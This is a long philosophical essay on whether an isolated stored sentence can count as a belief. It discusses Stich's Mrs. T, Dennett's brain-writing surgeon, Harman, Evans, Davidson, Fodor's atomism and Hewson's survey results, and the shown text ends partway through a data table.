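Stich calls beliefs "inferentially promiscuous", meaning that almost any belief can help lead to almost any other, given suitable further beliefs. For example, a person who believes that p, and then comes to believe that if p then q, may well conclude that q, whatever p and q are about. Stich doesn't claim that people draw every available conclusion or reason only validly. A subdoxastic state may also take part in something like inference, but only in a few specialized ways.

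Suppose that r is a rule of English grammar, and that someone believes that if r is a rule of English, the linguist Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken. If this person is a linguist who also believes that r is a rule of English, she will probably conclude that Chomsky is seriously mistaken. An ordinary speaker who accepts the conditional but merely stores r won't conclude anything about Chomsky. The same difference can appear within one person. The linguist also speaks English, so she stored r for years before she discovered it, during which she could not have used it as a premise against Chomsky or anyone else.

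The retinal example shows that the isolation affects inferences both to and from the stored information. Let d be the proposition that a dot at a certain place on the left retina lies five seconds of arc further toward the nose than the matching dot on the right retina. A scientist could come to believe d by reading an instrument or trusting a colleague. She could also infer d from any belief p if she accepted that if p then d. She could conclude almost anything from d, given the right additional beliefs. But the state in her visual system that records the same fact leads only to beliefs about apparent depth and perhaps a few other features of the scene, and she most likely cannot reach that state by inference from any of her beliefs.

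The criterion also explains Stich's verdict on the pupils. If one of Hess's subjects believed that both the earlobes and the pupils in the retouched photograph were larger, he might conclude that several facial features were larger. He would be unlikely to conclude this if he had the belief about the earlobes but only an unnoticed record of the pupils. He can use that record in this inference only after he forms a conscious belief about the pupils.

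This makes the complaint about Pautz's hunter-gatherer somewhat more precise. His brain produces a sentence about 117 things behind his head, and his only response is to scratch his ear. The sentence affects what he does, but only by one route. The same point also explains why calling a sentence "stored" does little to settle whether it is a belief. The linguist stored r both before and after her discovery, but what she could do with it changed.

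### Harman's objection

Harman had a much broader notion of belief. In Harman (1973), *Thought*, he defined mental states by their roles in a functional system, and he was willing to count states of the retina among a perceiver's beliefs. According to Stich, Harman started from the fact that people judge distance using cues such as overlapping surfaces and changes in texture. Harman found it natural to call this inference, just as we say that computers infer. He saw no level of visual experience that was not already a product of inference, so he traced the process back to the stimulation of the retina. He also held that inference is a relation among beliefs. The perceiver uses the stimulations "in the way one uses beliefs in inference", and Harman took this as a reason to count them among the perceiver's beliefs.

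Stich largely accepts the first step, but not Harman's ground for it. For Stich, it depends on whether the processes in perception resemble ordinary reasoning in important ways, not on how natural the word "inference" sounds. He thought that the computer models of the 1970s made this resemblance plausible without proving it. He rejects the principle in the second step. If perception involves inference among states that no one would ordinarily call beliefs, we can conclude that inference relates things other than beliefs. A later paper on perception, *Literal Perceptual Inference*, supports this option. It borrows Harman's own account of inference and argues that, although he framed it in terms of attitudes such as belief, it can also cover processes that operate on sensory representations.

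Stich thinks a factual question underlies the dispute, although he admits that it sounds like a dispute about the word "belief". The question is whether the two groups of states work differently. If they do, anyone who adopted Harman's usage would soon need a new word for the states we used to call beliefs.

Stich also asks what the perceiver is supposed to believe when light strikes his retina. Harman concedes that most perceivers know nothing about their retinas, so he could not say they believe that their retinas are being stimulated in a certain way. He answered that the stimulations themselves are the data, and that they represent in a non-linguistic way that might be impossible to put into words. According to Stich, further knowledge would not supply the words. Whatever sentence we proposed, the perceiver would have no access to the supposed belief and could hardly use it in reasoning,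 so we would hesitate to say that he believed it. Once we stop calling the state a belief, we can easily say what information it carries, namely that the dot is displaced by a certain amount.

Stich has the stronger position, although his argument doesn't refute Harman's usage. Both identify beliefs by what a state does. Harman counts a state as a belief if it serves as a premise somewhere in a person's reasoning, while Stich requires that it be able to serve as a premise nearly anywhere. Stich's narrower usage is more informative because it lets us say what changed when the linguist discovered the rule. His case that psychologists need the distinction is less complete. He shows that the two kinds of state differ and suspects that access and integration go together for some underlying reason, but he doesn't claim to know what it is.

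### The generality constraint

Gareth Evans proposed a related test in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). According to his generality constraint, a person can think that a is F only if she can also think that a is G, for every property G that she has a conception of. Someone who can think that this giraffe is tall, and who knows what it is to be hungry, must be able to think that this giraffe is hungry. Fodor used a similar feature of thought, systematicity, as evidence for mental sentences. He treated it as something normally true of thinkers that needs an explanation, whereas Evans made his constraint a condition of having thoughts at all.

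The state that records retinal disparity seems to fail the test. The visual system can register that a dot is displaced to the left, or by a greater amount, but not that the dot is expensive or that Chomsky is wrong about it, even if the person knows what those things would mean. The information serves only one task, and its parts can't be used elsewhere.

Evans's test is about recombining the parts of a thought, while Stich's is about what a person infers from the whole, so someone can pass one and fail the other. The pupil who learned "giraffes are mammals" for a quiz may be able to think that giraffes are reptiles, or that whales are mammals, and to that extent pass Evans's test, yet he draws no conclusions from the sentence. The generality constraint also applies to thoughts that a person merely entertains, so satisfying it can't show that she takes anything to be true. It helps determine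 whether a stored sentence means something to its holder, but integration bears more directly on whether the holder believes it.

### How much of the role a belief can lack

Very few beliefs do everything that functionalists list. Paralysis or a wish to deceive can stop someone from asserting what they believe, but they would assert it if that obstacle were gone. Stich treats the unconscious beliefs of psychoanalysis similarly. He thinks we might count a hidden state as a belief if there were evidence that some mechanism was actively blocking access to it, but he is much more reluctant to recognize beliefs that are by nature inaccessible to awareness.

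Some believers lack one of the links entirely. Dogs never assert anything, so anyone who grants that dogs have beliefs has to treat assertion as dispensable. A believer can also lack the link from perception for a single subject, such as colour. Stich (1983), in *A Content Theory of Belief*, describes a colour-blind man, once a store clerk and now a night watchman, who is looking at something red. Whether we would say without qualification that he believes it is red depends on our purposes. Stich holds that one state can resemble another in its links to inference but differ in its links to the senses, and that which resemblance matters depends on the context. On that view, no fixed amount of the causal role is enough for belief in every conversation.

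Lewis allowed for gaps differently, by requiring only that a person's states come near enough to fitting the platitudes. Similarly, if the detective said that Y went up to the attic at 11:17 and the right time was 11:37, the story would be strictly true of nobody, but the listeners would still know who Y was. Lewis admitted that nearness is hard to analyse, and functionalists have had trouble saying which clauses a state could violate and still count. Some, including Loar, require very little rationality. On their view, people can't in general hold obviously contradictory beliefs or act against what they sincerely say they want most.

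This tolerance applies first to the whole system, and it may not help with a single odd sentence in an otherwise ordinary mind. The platitudes describe what beliefs typically do. A sentence that did nothing could still be in the same kind of state as the thousands around it that behave normally, and a functionalist who classifies states by kind could count it as an idle belief. Stich's criterion depends on the routes open to the particular state, so it counts against calling the idle sentence a belief. But he says only that subdoxastic states are "largely" isolated and have "comparatively" few routes to and from beliefs, and he doesn't say how many routes would be enough. A sentence that its owner readily asserts but can no longer connect with anything falls between the linguist's belief about r and the speaker's stored rule. Stich's Mrs. T, who gradually lost her memory, had such a sentence,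 and philosophers still dispute whether her opinion about President McKinley's assassination was a belief.

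## The objection that an isolated sentence is not a belief

If believing something means having a sentence in one's belief box, a skilled enough surgeon should be able to give someone a belief by writing a sentence into that box. In a talk for Big Think, Daniel Dennett imagines a neurosurgeon who writes into a patient's brain the false sentence that she has an older brother living in Cleveland. When she wakes up, someone asks whether she has any siblings. She answers that she has an older brother in Cleveland, and the person asks for his name.

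She might make up an answer, saying that his name is Alfonso, he drives a taxi, and he lives in the suburbs with his wife and two kids. People with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, sometimes invent details like this. In that case, Dennett says, the surgeon has put in something that generates many beliefs rather than a single belief. Or she might wonder why she said such a thing and take it back. Then the surgeon hasn't put in a belief, because she gave it up as soon as she thought about it. Dennett concludes that a belief has to be connected to many others, and that nobody could have this one by itself.

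Dennett first published the case in 1975 in *Brain Writing and Mind Reading*, reprinted in *Brainstorms* (1978). In that version the patient is called Tom, and the case illustrates one of six conditions that a code in the brain must meet to count as a record of someone's beliefs. One condition is that the decoded sentences fit the person's life and obvious opinions. If too many were unlikely or plainly untrue, finding them would be like finding the Lord's Prayer written in freckles on a man's back. Another condition, the one Tom's case illustrates, is that the sentences be mostly consistent with each other. Tom either takes the statement about his brother back at once, or says he doesn't know the name, denies knowing anything about a brother, and asserts that he is an only child with an older brother in Cleveland.

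The invented details appear only in a footnote to the paper, where Dennett credits Joan Straumanis with pointing out some experimental evidence for a further outcome, in which Tom unconsciously fabricates a web of beliefs around the inserted one, as an oyster forms a pearl. His conclusion was also more cautious than in the talk. He wrote that the case shows only that a surgeon would have to wire in many other beliefs along with the one he wanted, not that wiring in beliefs is impossible. Researchers who edit single facts into language models face a similar problem.

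### Isolation or contradiction

Tom's new sentence is unsupported by his other beliefs and contradicts some of them. To separate these problems, suppose that Tom grew up in an orphanage and knows nothing about his family. The surgeon writes in the same sentence, and this time it contradicts none of his beliefs. When a friend asks for the brother's name, "I don't know" is a sensible answer. Tom might search the Cleveland phone book for people with his surname. He would be puzzled about how he had learned of this brother, but it would be hard to deny that he believed he had one.

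The orphan's case is consistent with Dennett's view, because the sentence quickly combines with what he already believes about brothers, cities and phone books. But the surgeon didn't have to supply any of those beliefs. The example suggests that Tom disavows the sentence in the original case largely because it contradicts his other beliefs, and that a new belief may need fewer accompanying beliefs than Dennett implies.

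The patient's disavowal could also mean that she gave up a real belief, as people sometimes do after a moment's thought. A man who wakes up on Saturday thinking it is Friday may soon remember what day it is, but we would still say that he briefly believed it was Friday. To conclude that the patient never believed she had a brother, Dennett must also assume that a belief can survive at least a little reflection.

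The outcome in which the patient invents details is also unclear, because the story fits two explanations. A natural one is that she comes up with "Alfonso" because she thinks she has a brother and assumes she must know his name. If so, the inserted sentence was already working as a belief before she invented any details to go with it. Dennett suggests instead that she is embarrassed to have said something without knowing the answers to obvious questions about it.

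The 1975 paper also has an example without a contradiction. A character in Chekhov's *Three Sisters* reads aloud from a journal that "Balzac was married in Berditchev". Dennett remembers the sentence and thinks it is probably true, and if someone offered him a thousand dollars to say where Balzac was married, he would say Berditchev. He still denies that it is one of his beliefs. The sentence has few links to anything else he thinks, since he doesn't know where Berditchev is. But he has also never accepted it as settled, and people often bet on guesses, so he may deny that it is a belief more because he isn't convinced of it than because it has so few links.

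### Mrs. T

In *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*, Stich (1983) describes a case of memory loss that involves no contradiction. Mrs. T was a real person who worked for his family when he was a child, though he idealizes her history somewhat. As a young woman she followed politics closely, and the assassination of President William McKinley in 1901 shocked her deeply. In her sixties she still often told the story and explained how it had affected the politics of the day. In her seventies she began to lose her memory. She first forgot recent events, such as who had won a Senate race she was following, then the difference between the Senate and the House, then what a president does, and then who George Washington was.

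A few weeks before her death, someone asked her what had happened to McKinley, and she said he was assassinated. But she couldn't say whether he was alive or dead. She didn't know what an assassination was, or whether an assassinated person dies. She didn't remember what dying was and couldn't say whether she had died herself. When asked again about McKinley, she replied confidently that he was assassinated.

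Almost everyone to whom Stich described the case said that by then Mrs. T did not believe that McKinley was assassinated. Someone who defines belief by its causal role seems forced to disagree. Stich gives the argument for a theory of inner sentences and says that a parallel one applies to functionalism. It goes roughly like this:

1. A mental sentence is the belief that McKinley was assassinated because of its causal role.
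2. This role includes the causes and effects the sentence would have in other circumstances. Stich and Otto both believe that all men are mortal. Stich once inferred from this that Socrates was mortal, but Otto, who has never heard of Socrates, did not. They share the belief because Otto would draw the same conclusion if he came to believe that Socrates was a man.
3. Mrs. T's illness erased many of her other sentences but left her ability to reason intact.
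4. So if someone restored the erased sentences, "McKinley was assassinated" would again lead her to conclude that he was dead, just as it did in her prime.
5. The sentence therefore has the same causal role as before, and Mrs. T still believes that McKinley was assassinated.

A functionalist might question the third step. Arguably, knowing what death is includes being able to tell a dead bird from a sleeping one, and Mrs. T may have lost that ability along with her other sentences. If so, her remaining sentence no longer has its old links to perception, and its role has changed. Stich stipulates that the illness affected only her memory, and he admits that neurologists were far from understanding in detail what happens in such patients.

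But losing links to perception doesn't usually prevent belief. Stich imagines telling Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, that there was a cat in the next room. If she accepted the report, we would say that she came to believe the same thing as a sighted person who accepted it. Keller presumably knew plenty of other things about cats and rooms, whereas Mrs. T has almost nothing left to connect with "assassinated". So this objection also depends on her missing beliefs.

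### Paul and the child

Unlike Mrs. T, who once understood her sentence, Stich's next character, Paul, has never understood his. Future scientists develop a theory with many new concepts, and it includes the sentence "Hydrogen atoms are single-petaled superheterodyning negentropy flowers". By accident, this sentence alone ends up in the belief box of Paul, who lives today. It sometimes leads him to say the words aloud, but otherwise it does very little, because he has none of the scientists' other sentences for it to combine with. If he had them, it would do for him what it does for the scientists. By the reasoning that applied to Mrs. T, Paul shares their belief. Stich thinks this conflicts with common sense, on which Paul's sentence hardly counts as a belief at all.

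A more familiar example is the formula E = mc². Most literate Americans over the age of seven will affirm it, Stich says, including his own eight-year-old son. Stich is strongly inclined to think that his son's belief is very different from the one the boy will express with the same formula in ten or twenty years, if he stays interested in science. By then the boy will believe much more about energy, mass and light, though the formula's causal potential needn't have changed much.

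Mrs. T and Paul lack the concepts needed to understand their sentences, but Dennett's patient understands hers. She knows what a brother is and that Cleveland is a city, but she has no other beliefs about this brother. The child is harder to classify. He may know which words the letters stand for, and that the formula is famous and true, without understanding what it means physically. Stich denies that the child has the same belief as the physicist, but not that he has a belief.

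### Three claims about neighbouring beliefs

Philosophers who say that isolated beliefs are impossible may mean any of three things. With "neighbours" as shorthand for related beliefs, the claims are:

- **Content:** A sentence has no definite meaning for its holder unless she has neighbouring beliefs.
- **Attitude:** Even a sentence that its holder understands is not one she believes unless it has neighbours.
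- **Attribution:** Nobody has good grounds for saying that a person believes something unless they can also attribute neighbouring beliefs to her.

The cases of Mrs. T and Paul support the content claim but provide little evidence about the attitude claim, because there is no point in asking whether someone believes a thing she doesn't understand. The child's case supports only the weaker claim that a sentence's neighbours affect what it means to its holder. Of the four cases, only that of Dennett's patient bears directly on the attitude claim, and as the orphan showed, her case also involves contradiction.

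The content claim does not follow directly from these cases. Stich refuses to say what the content of Mrs. T's belief is, because he thinks everyday psychology has no notion of "the content" of a belief and the question makes no sense until someone defines the term. He instead reports when people are willing to describe a state as the belief that p. This supports the content claim only if such descriptions are a good guide to what the sentence means to its holder. He also warns that our judgments about what imaginary people believe change easily with the wording of the question, and that negative evidence of this kind rarely defeats a theory without a better one to replace it.

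A sentence's neighbours can't be all that fixes its content, as Twin Earth already suggested. Stich gives a more everyday example. A modern American has picked up a few facts about Dwight Eisenhower, whom he knows only as Ike, and a Victorian has picked up a few about Reginald Angell-James, a politician also called Ike. By coincidence, they remember the same things, including that Ike was a politician who played golf a lot. The two men's sentences have the same causal potential, and so do the neighbouring sentences. Most people Stich asked still said that the men had different beliefs, because the beliefs were about different people.

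The attribution claim has the best support from ordinary practice. Suppose that Jack Ruby, who shot Lee Harvey Oswald, had told the court that he didn't know his gun was loaded. Dennett doubts that we could make sense of a neurologist who claimed to have scientific evidence that this was true, given the little we know about Ruby's life. He also argues that we can attribute one belief only if we can attribute indefinitely many others. For example, if we say someone believes that 100 is less than 101, we will expect her to believe that it is less than 102.

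But a lack of grounds for attributing a belief doesn't show that the belief isn't there. Dennett comes close to inferring that it does in the case of Sam, a respected art critic who praises and promotes his son's mediocre paintings. Sam may be doing this out of loyalty, or love may have blinded him to their faults, and everything he says or does could fit either explanation. Even if a scientist found that Sam's last thought was "My consolation is that I fathered a great artist", Sam might have been deceiving himself. Dennett then asks whether we should be so sure that Sam had one belief and not the other. This is a reasonable question for someone who takes beliefs to be whatever best makes sense of a person's behaviour, but someone who takes them to be inner sentences can reply that Sam has one of the two beliefs and that we may never find out which.

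### Davidson's network argument

Donald Davidson uses the way we attribute beliefs to argue that a creature can't have one belief without a network of others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates his argument with a dog that chases a squirrel and barks up the tree the squirrel has climbed. We would naturally say that the dog believes the squirrel is in the tree. But the dog may not know that trees have roots or need water to grow, so it doesn't really have our concept of a tree, and our description seems inaccurate. Davidson says we can't find a better description either. He holds that a belief with a specific content requires a rich network of other beliefs with specific contents, and he thinks a dog's mental life is too simple for that. He concludes that the dog has no beliefs.

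Several philosophers have replied that the dog has a fairly rich understanding of trees, though a different one from ours. It knows about their scents and their use in marking territory, which we mostly ignore. Some human beliefs also have few connections to other beliefs. A person untrained in chemistry can apparently believe that boron is a chemical element while knowing very little else about it. And if nobody's beliefs match anyone else's exactly, as holists tend to think, then our descriptions of other people's beliefs are approximate too, so it is unclear why an approximate description should count against the dog's having beliefs.

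The replies are persuasive about dogs, but they mainly challenge Davidson's view of how rich a network of beliefs must be. The person who believes that boron is an element knows at least that elements are kinds of stuff, and could conclude that boron is one of the things chemists study. Paul can't do anything comparable with "negentropy flowers". So one could reject Davidson's conclusion about the dog and still accept a modest form of the content claim, on which a few related beliefs are enough.

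### The argument from gradual change

Holists also have an argument that doesn't depend on isolated sentences. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, Ani and Sanjay both say that salmon are fish. Ani thinks whales are fish too, and Sanjay doesn't. An atomist would say that they have the same belief about salmon, because a belief's content doesn't depend in any general way on one's other beliefs. Suppose that Ani's opinions about fish slowly become stranger, until she thinks that a fish is any animal on Earth in regular contact with Martians, and that only salmon, whales, leopards and banana slugs qualify. She and Sanjay then plainly don't mean the same thing by "salmon are fish", but no single change in her opinions seems to be the one that stopped them sharing a belief. The holist concludes that sameness of belief comes in degrees, and that even a small difference in surrounding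 beliefs may make a subtle difference to the belief about salmon.

The same thing can happen within one life, as when someone accepts "Leibniz was a metaphysician" both before and after studying philosophy. Mrs. T's decline is similar, but in reverse. Nobody would say that forgetting the result of a Senate race changed what she believed about McKinley. By the end she no longer seemed to believe he was assassinated, yet there was probably no particular day when she stopped. Stalnaker suggests that a child can half believe that Daddy is a doctor, and this idea fits the years in between quite well.

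Shakespeare and a modern doctor both seem to believe that blood is red, but their other beliefs about blood and colour differ greatly. An objection to holism is that it has trouble explaining how their beliefs that blood is red could even be similar. A holist could try to say which differences matter a lot and which hardly matter, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there have been no influential attempts to do this. Fodor and Ernest Lepore wrote a book criticising the arguments for holism.

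The argument proves less than the holist wants. If a man with a full beard plucks out one whisker a day, he will eventually have no beard, though no single whisker makes the difference. It doesn't follow that he had less than a full beard after the first day. Similarly, Ani and Sanjay could share exactly the same belief through many small disagreements, then reach a stage where it is unclear whether they share it, and finally one where they clearly don't. Because Ani has plenty of other beliefs about fish at every stage, her case shows at most that a belief's content varies with the beliefs around it, not that a sentence with no others around it would mean nothing.

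### What a functionalist can change

A functionalist could accept that Mrs. T still believes McKinley was assassinated, and say that most people are wrong about her. As with secret scrambling, this is easier for someone who isn't trying to analyse the ordinary concept of belief. It also doesn't turn every stored sentence into a belief, because Mrs. T, unlike the drawer, would start drawing conclusions as soon as someone restored her other sentences. But the functionalist would have to accept that she has a belief she can't explain or use except by repeating it.

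Another option is to require actual connections as well as potential ones. If this means that two people share a belief only when it has led each of them to the same conclusions, the requirement is far too strong. Stich's belief that all men are mortal would differ from Otto's, because only Stich has drawn the conclusion about Socrates. Hardly any two people would believe the same thing, and Otto's belief would change whenever he drew a new conclusion from it.

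A milder requirement is that the sentence have some neighbouring beliefs in its holder's mind at the moment, whichever ones they are. These can't all be stored sentences, because people believe far more than they could store, as the planets example showed. The brain must work out most of what they believe when the need arises. Dennett argues that it can't do this with stored sentences alone, because it would also need something to look up and interpret them, and something else to interpret the instructions for that. So even the neighbouring beliefs a person actually has are largely things she could infer.

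The functionalist could therefore ask what a person could do with the sentence given the beliefs she has now, and ignore what she could do if we gave her others. Otto passes this test, because he can conclude that his uncle is mortal even though he has never heard of Socrates. Mrs. T and Paul fail it. Whether Dennett's patient passes depends on how we tell her story. She passes for as long as she can infer from the sentence that her parents had another child, but fails if she only repeats it.

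This seems the best repair, but it has two problems. The functionalist has to say how many inferences are enough, and the example of boron suggests that the number must be quite small. A person could also lose a belief while the sentence itself stayed the same, much as a woman can become a widow because her husband dies in another country. Such changes are ordinary, but this one is more awkward for a theory on which beliefs explain what people do. When Mrs. T was sixty, her belief explained why she said that McKinley was assassinated. In her last weeks the same state still made her say it, but the functionalist could no longer call that state a belief.

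A functionalist who wants to avoid this could put the requirement into a separate theory of meaning. Perhaps "assassinated" has its usual meaning for Mrs. T only if she believes that assassinating someone involves killing them. Even an atomist can accept this, since atomism allows a belief's content to depend on a few special beliefs, such as definitions. It would explain why Mrs. T doesn't believe that McKinley was assassinated, and the rest of her opinions wouldn't matter. But it would make no difference in the case of Dennett's patient, who knows what all her words mean. It also doesn't obviously help with the child. He could learn that E is energy, m is mass and c is the speed of light, and most of us would still hesitate to say that he believes what a physicist does.

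## The reply that a single sentence can be believed on its own

Atomists mainly deny that a sentence needs neighbouring beliefs to have a definite meaning for its holder. Jerry Fodor defended atomism in the chapter on meaning holism in *Psychosemantics* (1987), and again with Ernest Lepore in *Holism* (1992). In a passage quoted in Dennett's *Granny's Campaign for Safe Science* (1991), Fodor accepts that a state is a belief because of its connections to inputs, outputs and other mental states. He denies that those connections also make it the belief that p rather than the belief that q. On this view, if a woman's mind uses a sentence as a belief, the sentence can mean that giraffes are mammals whatever else she thinks about giraffes.

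According to Jacob (2020), in *Coping with informational atomism*, Fodor resisted holism because he thought that it led to relativism, which offended him, and that it threatened the laws of psychology. Senor (1992), in *Two-factor theories, meaning holism, and intentionalistic psychology*, explains the second worry. If the content of a belief depends on everything the believer considers relevant to its truth, hardly any two people share a belief. A law about people who believe that it is going to rain might then apply to only one person. Pessin (1995), in *In Defense of Conceptual Holism*, replies that holism has such problems in principle but can avoid them in practice. An unwelcome consequence doesn't refute a theory, so Fodor and Lepore also attacked the arguments for holism.

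### Some other beliefs, or particular ones

Perhaps nobody could have exactly one belief. Fodor and Lepore's main logical point is that holism wouldn't follow. "A belief needs other beliefs" can mean two things, and Ludwig (1993), in *Is Content Holism Incoherent?*, quotes their statements of both. With Bp for "she believes p" and □ for "necessarily", they come to this:

The weak claim, ∀p □(Bp → ∃q (q ≠ p ∧ Bq)), is that nobody can believe any p without believing something else. The strong claim, ∀p ∃q (q ≠ p ∧ □(Bp → Bq)), is that for every p there is a particular other thing that everyone who believes p must also believe.

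In the weak claim, "there is some q" comes after "necessarily", so q can vary from one believer to the next. In the strong claim, that phrase comes first, so q must be the same for every possible believer in p.

Ludwig uses the alphabet as an example. Nothing can be a letter unless it belongs to a system with other letters, but b doesn't need any particular other letter. It was a letter in Old English, which had the letter thorn and no j. So the weak claim is true of letters, and the strong claim is false. Holism goes further than either, since it makes each belief depend on a broad range of the others, or even on all of them.

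Dennett's story of the surgeon who can't write in one belief without many more supports at most the weak claim. The patient may need some other beliefs in order to believe that she has a brother in Cleveland, but the story doesn't show which ones. Fodor and Lepore saw little interest in the weak claim, because it puts no limits on which contents go together. But it matters to the problem of the stored sentence, because if it is true, a brain or a machine that held exactly one sentence would believe nothing.

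Ludwig also argues that the most extreme holism contradicts itself. Two beliefs are distinct only if someone could have at least one of them without the other. Believing that something is a giraffe may require believing that something is an animal, but someone could believe that something is an animal without believing that something is a giraffe, so these are two beliefs. If each of a person's beliefs depended on all the rest, she couldn't have any without the others, so by this test she would have only one. Yet holists say that every believer has many. Ludwig doubts that anyone has seriously held so extreme a view, so refuting it does little to help the atomist.

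### Truths of meaning and truths of fact

Anyone defending the strong claim has to say which other beliefs a given belief requires. Believing that McKinley was assassinated seems to require believing that assassinating someone involves killing them, but not that he was shot in Buffalo, which many people have forgotten or never knew. The natural explanation is that the first is true because of what "assassinate" means (an analytic truth), while the second is a fact about 1901 (a synthetic truth). If this distinction is sound, the strong claim can be limited to analytic truths, so that a belief depends on a few others but not on all of them.

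W. V. Quine attacked the distinction in 1951. He argued that attempts to define "true by meaning" rely on notions such as sameness of meaning, which need the same explanation. He also held that people could give up any statement if enough of their other opinions changed. Suppose someone once took "mammals bear live young" to be part of what "mammal" means. Zoologists now count the platypus, which lays eggs, as a mammal. Quine thought that in cases like this, nothing settles whether they discovered that an old belief about mammals was false or changed the meaning of the word.

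H. P. Grice and P. F. Strawson replied in 1956 that people apply the distinction to new examples without much trouble. If a neighbour says his three-year-old understands an advanced theory in logic, we don't believe him, but if he says the child is an adult, we don't know what he means. This is good evidence that people notice some difference, although a follower of Quine could say that the second remark merely conflicts with something we would be extremely reluctant to give up.

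Fodor followed Quine in rejecting analytic truth, which Rey (2018) lists among Fodor's main proposals, and used that rejection against holism. According to Senor, Fodor thought that every argument for holism has the same form. The first premise is that some of a belief's connections help to fix its content. The second is that no principled line separates those connections from the rest, so either all of them fix the content or none do. The conclusion is that all of them do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* shows how quickly the connections spread, from "squirrel" to "animal" to "koala" to "Australia". Fodor accepted both premises but concluded that none of the connections fix the content.

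A vague line, like the one between having a beard and not having one, would be enough to avoid this choice. Some connections could matter to content even if others were borderline. The atomist therefore has to show that there is no line, sharp or vague. Quine's arguments were meant to show this, and philosophers still disagree about whether they succeed.

### Content from the world

If a thinker's other beliefs don't give her mental words their content, something else must. Fodor proposed that causal links to things in the world do. On the simplest version of this view, a mental word means *giraffe* because giraffes cause her to use it. But this version makes error impossible. If an okapi in bad light also caused her to use the word, the word would mean *giraffe or okapi in bad light*, and she would be right to apply it to the okapi. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

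Fodor replied that okapis cause the word only because giraffes do, and not the other way around. If giraffes stopped causing the word, okapis would stop too, but if the light improved and okapis no longer caused it, giraffes still would. The word therefore means *giraffe*, and applying it to an okapi is a mistake. It is doubtful whether this reply works. The blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* reports that philosophers with ties to Rutgers, where Fodor taught, told its author that nobody ever properly solved the disjunction problem. The author thought the causal theories had at least made progress.

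The person who knows little about boron except that it is an element has probably never knowingly handled any. Her word is still causally linked to boron through teachers, textbooks and chemists. In 1979, Tyler Burge made a related point about meaning with the example of a patient who tells his doctor that his arthritis has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis affects only joints, and the patient accepts that he was wrong. Burge held that the patient had falsely believed he had arthritis in his thigh. The patient had the same concept as the doctor, though he understood it less well, because he left the word's meaning to people who knew more.

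Similarly, a person who thinks that boron is a gas is wrong about boron rather than right about some other stuff. Another person may know only that boron goes into heat-resistant glass, and have no idea that it is an element. The two share hardly any opinions about boron, but one can tell the other something about it and be understood. That is what we would expect if the strong claim were false of beliefs about boron. But both know at least that boron is some kind of stuff. If a third person said that boron was a prime number, it would be much less clear that he had any belief about boron.

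An atomist can also say that Shakespeare and a modern physician share the belief that blood is red, because their words for blood and redness are linked to the same fluid and colour. Physicians in Shakespeare's time commonly taught that the liver makes blood and that blood is one of four fluids that govern temperament. A modern physician rejects both ideas, and the atomist can explain why this is a disagreement about blood rather than a change of subject.

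Both examples are better evidence about what beliefs refer to than about their whole content. A holist can agree that Shakespeare and the physician are thinking of the same fluid and the same colour, but say that they think of them differently. Such differences seem to matter. Senor repeats Fodor's example of Oedipus, who wanted to marry Jocasta but did not want to marry his mother, although Jocasta was his mother. If content were only what the words refer to, the two desires would have the same content. A defender of inner sentences can answer that Oedipus had two mental sentences with one content, just as David could have a sentence about Bart without having one about the president of Yale. This answer keeps atomism about content, but it explains behaviour by differences between sentences rather than differences in content.

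Some philosophers say that content has two components, one from a state's links to the world and the other from its role in thinking. Fodor objected that the two components could give the same thought different truth conditions. A thought might be true if dogs are animals, judging by its causes, but true if grass is purple, judging by its role. Senor replies that on the versions Ned Block and Colin McGinn defend, neither component is a complete content, so the thought doesn't have two contents that could conflict. If Senor is right, a causal theory can explain what Shakespeare's belief is about without showing that his other beliefs contribute nothing to its content.

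### What Mrs. T lost

Mrs. T is a harder case for the atomist, because she went on saying that McKinley was assassinated when she no longer knew what death was. She could still use the sentence as a premise. In an example from Aydede's *Syntax, Content, and Functionalism* (1993), if she also accepted "if McKinley was assassinated, he was buried in Ohio", she could infer that he was buried in Ohio. So she seems to have the attitude of belief toward the sentence. If the sentence also keeps its meaning, she still believes that McKinley was assassinated.

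An atomist could try to explain away the verdict that Mrs. T does not believe McKinley was assassinated. Aydede thinks that Stich fails to distinguish beliefs from our ascriptions of them, and adds that Fodor made a similar complaint in *Psychosemantics*. We may refuse to say that Mrs. T has this belief because anyone who heard us would expect her to think McKinley was dead, but the ascription might be true even if it is misleading. However, people hesitate to ascribe the belief even after hearing everything about her condition, when the ascription could no longer mislead them.

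A more promising reply is that Mrs. T had lost the concept of assassination. Fodor can't say she lost it simply by forgetting facts, because he held that having a concept depends on what a person can think about, not on what she knows (Fodor 2004). He could say that her illness broke the causal link. When she was younger, news that a gunman had killed a president would have made her think of an assassination, because she knew about guns, killing and presidents. By the end, she could have watched a gunman kill a president without the word coming to mind. Fodor allowed that beliefs can carry a causal link without being part of the meaning. On this account, she needed some beliefs to keep the link working, but no particular ones.

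But the atomist has already let people get their links from others. If chemists can connect a beginner's word to boron, historians can presumably connect Mrs. T's word to assassinations, since she learned it in the ordinary way and is repeating the word they use. An atomist who wants to exclude her could require that anyone who relies on experts be ready to accept correction, as Burge's patient was. But Mrs. T might well agree, if told, that assassinated people are dead, and then forget it. The atomist could instead require her to know that assassination is something that happens to people. That would exclude her, but it would also make one particular belief necessary, and a philosopher who accepts Quine's criticism has no obvious way to justify choosing that one.

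### Hewson's experiment

Stich reported what people told him about Mrs. T, but he didn't run an experiment. Hewson, in *Empirical Evidence Regarding the Folk Psychological Concept of Belief*, tested another of Stich's cases, in which two men remember the same few facts about two different politicians called Ike. Stich expected people to say that the men had different beliefs, because they were thinking of different politicians.

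The 150 participants were 15 psychology undergraduates and 135 people who answered by email. Each participant read a version of the Ike story and a version of a new story about identical twins, Sam and Jim, then said whether the two believers in each story had the same belief. In half of the questionnaires, the question included the words "for the purposes of predicting their behaviour". In the rest, it included no purpose.

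In the twin story, two women look out of their windows and each thinks that Sam is walking past, but one is looking at Jim. In the first version, both women know Sam well. In the second, the woman who sees Sam has never met him. She knows only Jim, whom she calls "Sam". The table gives the percentages of people who answered "same", answered "different", or gave no clear answer.

| Story | No purpose given | To predict behaviour |
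|---|---|---|
| Ike, stressing differences (Stich's version) | 40 / 37 / 23 | 39 / 26 / 35 |
| Ike, stressing similarities | 41 / 22 / 37 | 60 / 10 / 30 |
| Twins, both women know Sam | 69 / 14 / 17 | 67 / 11 / 22 |
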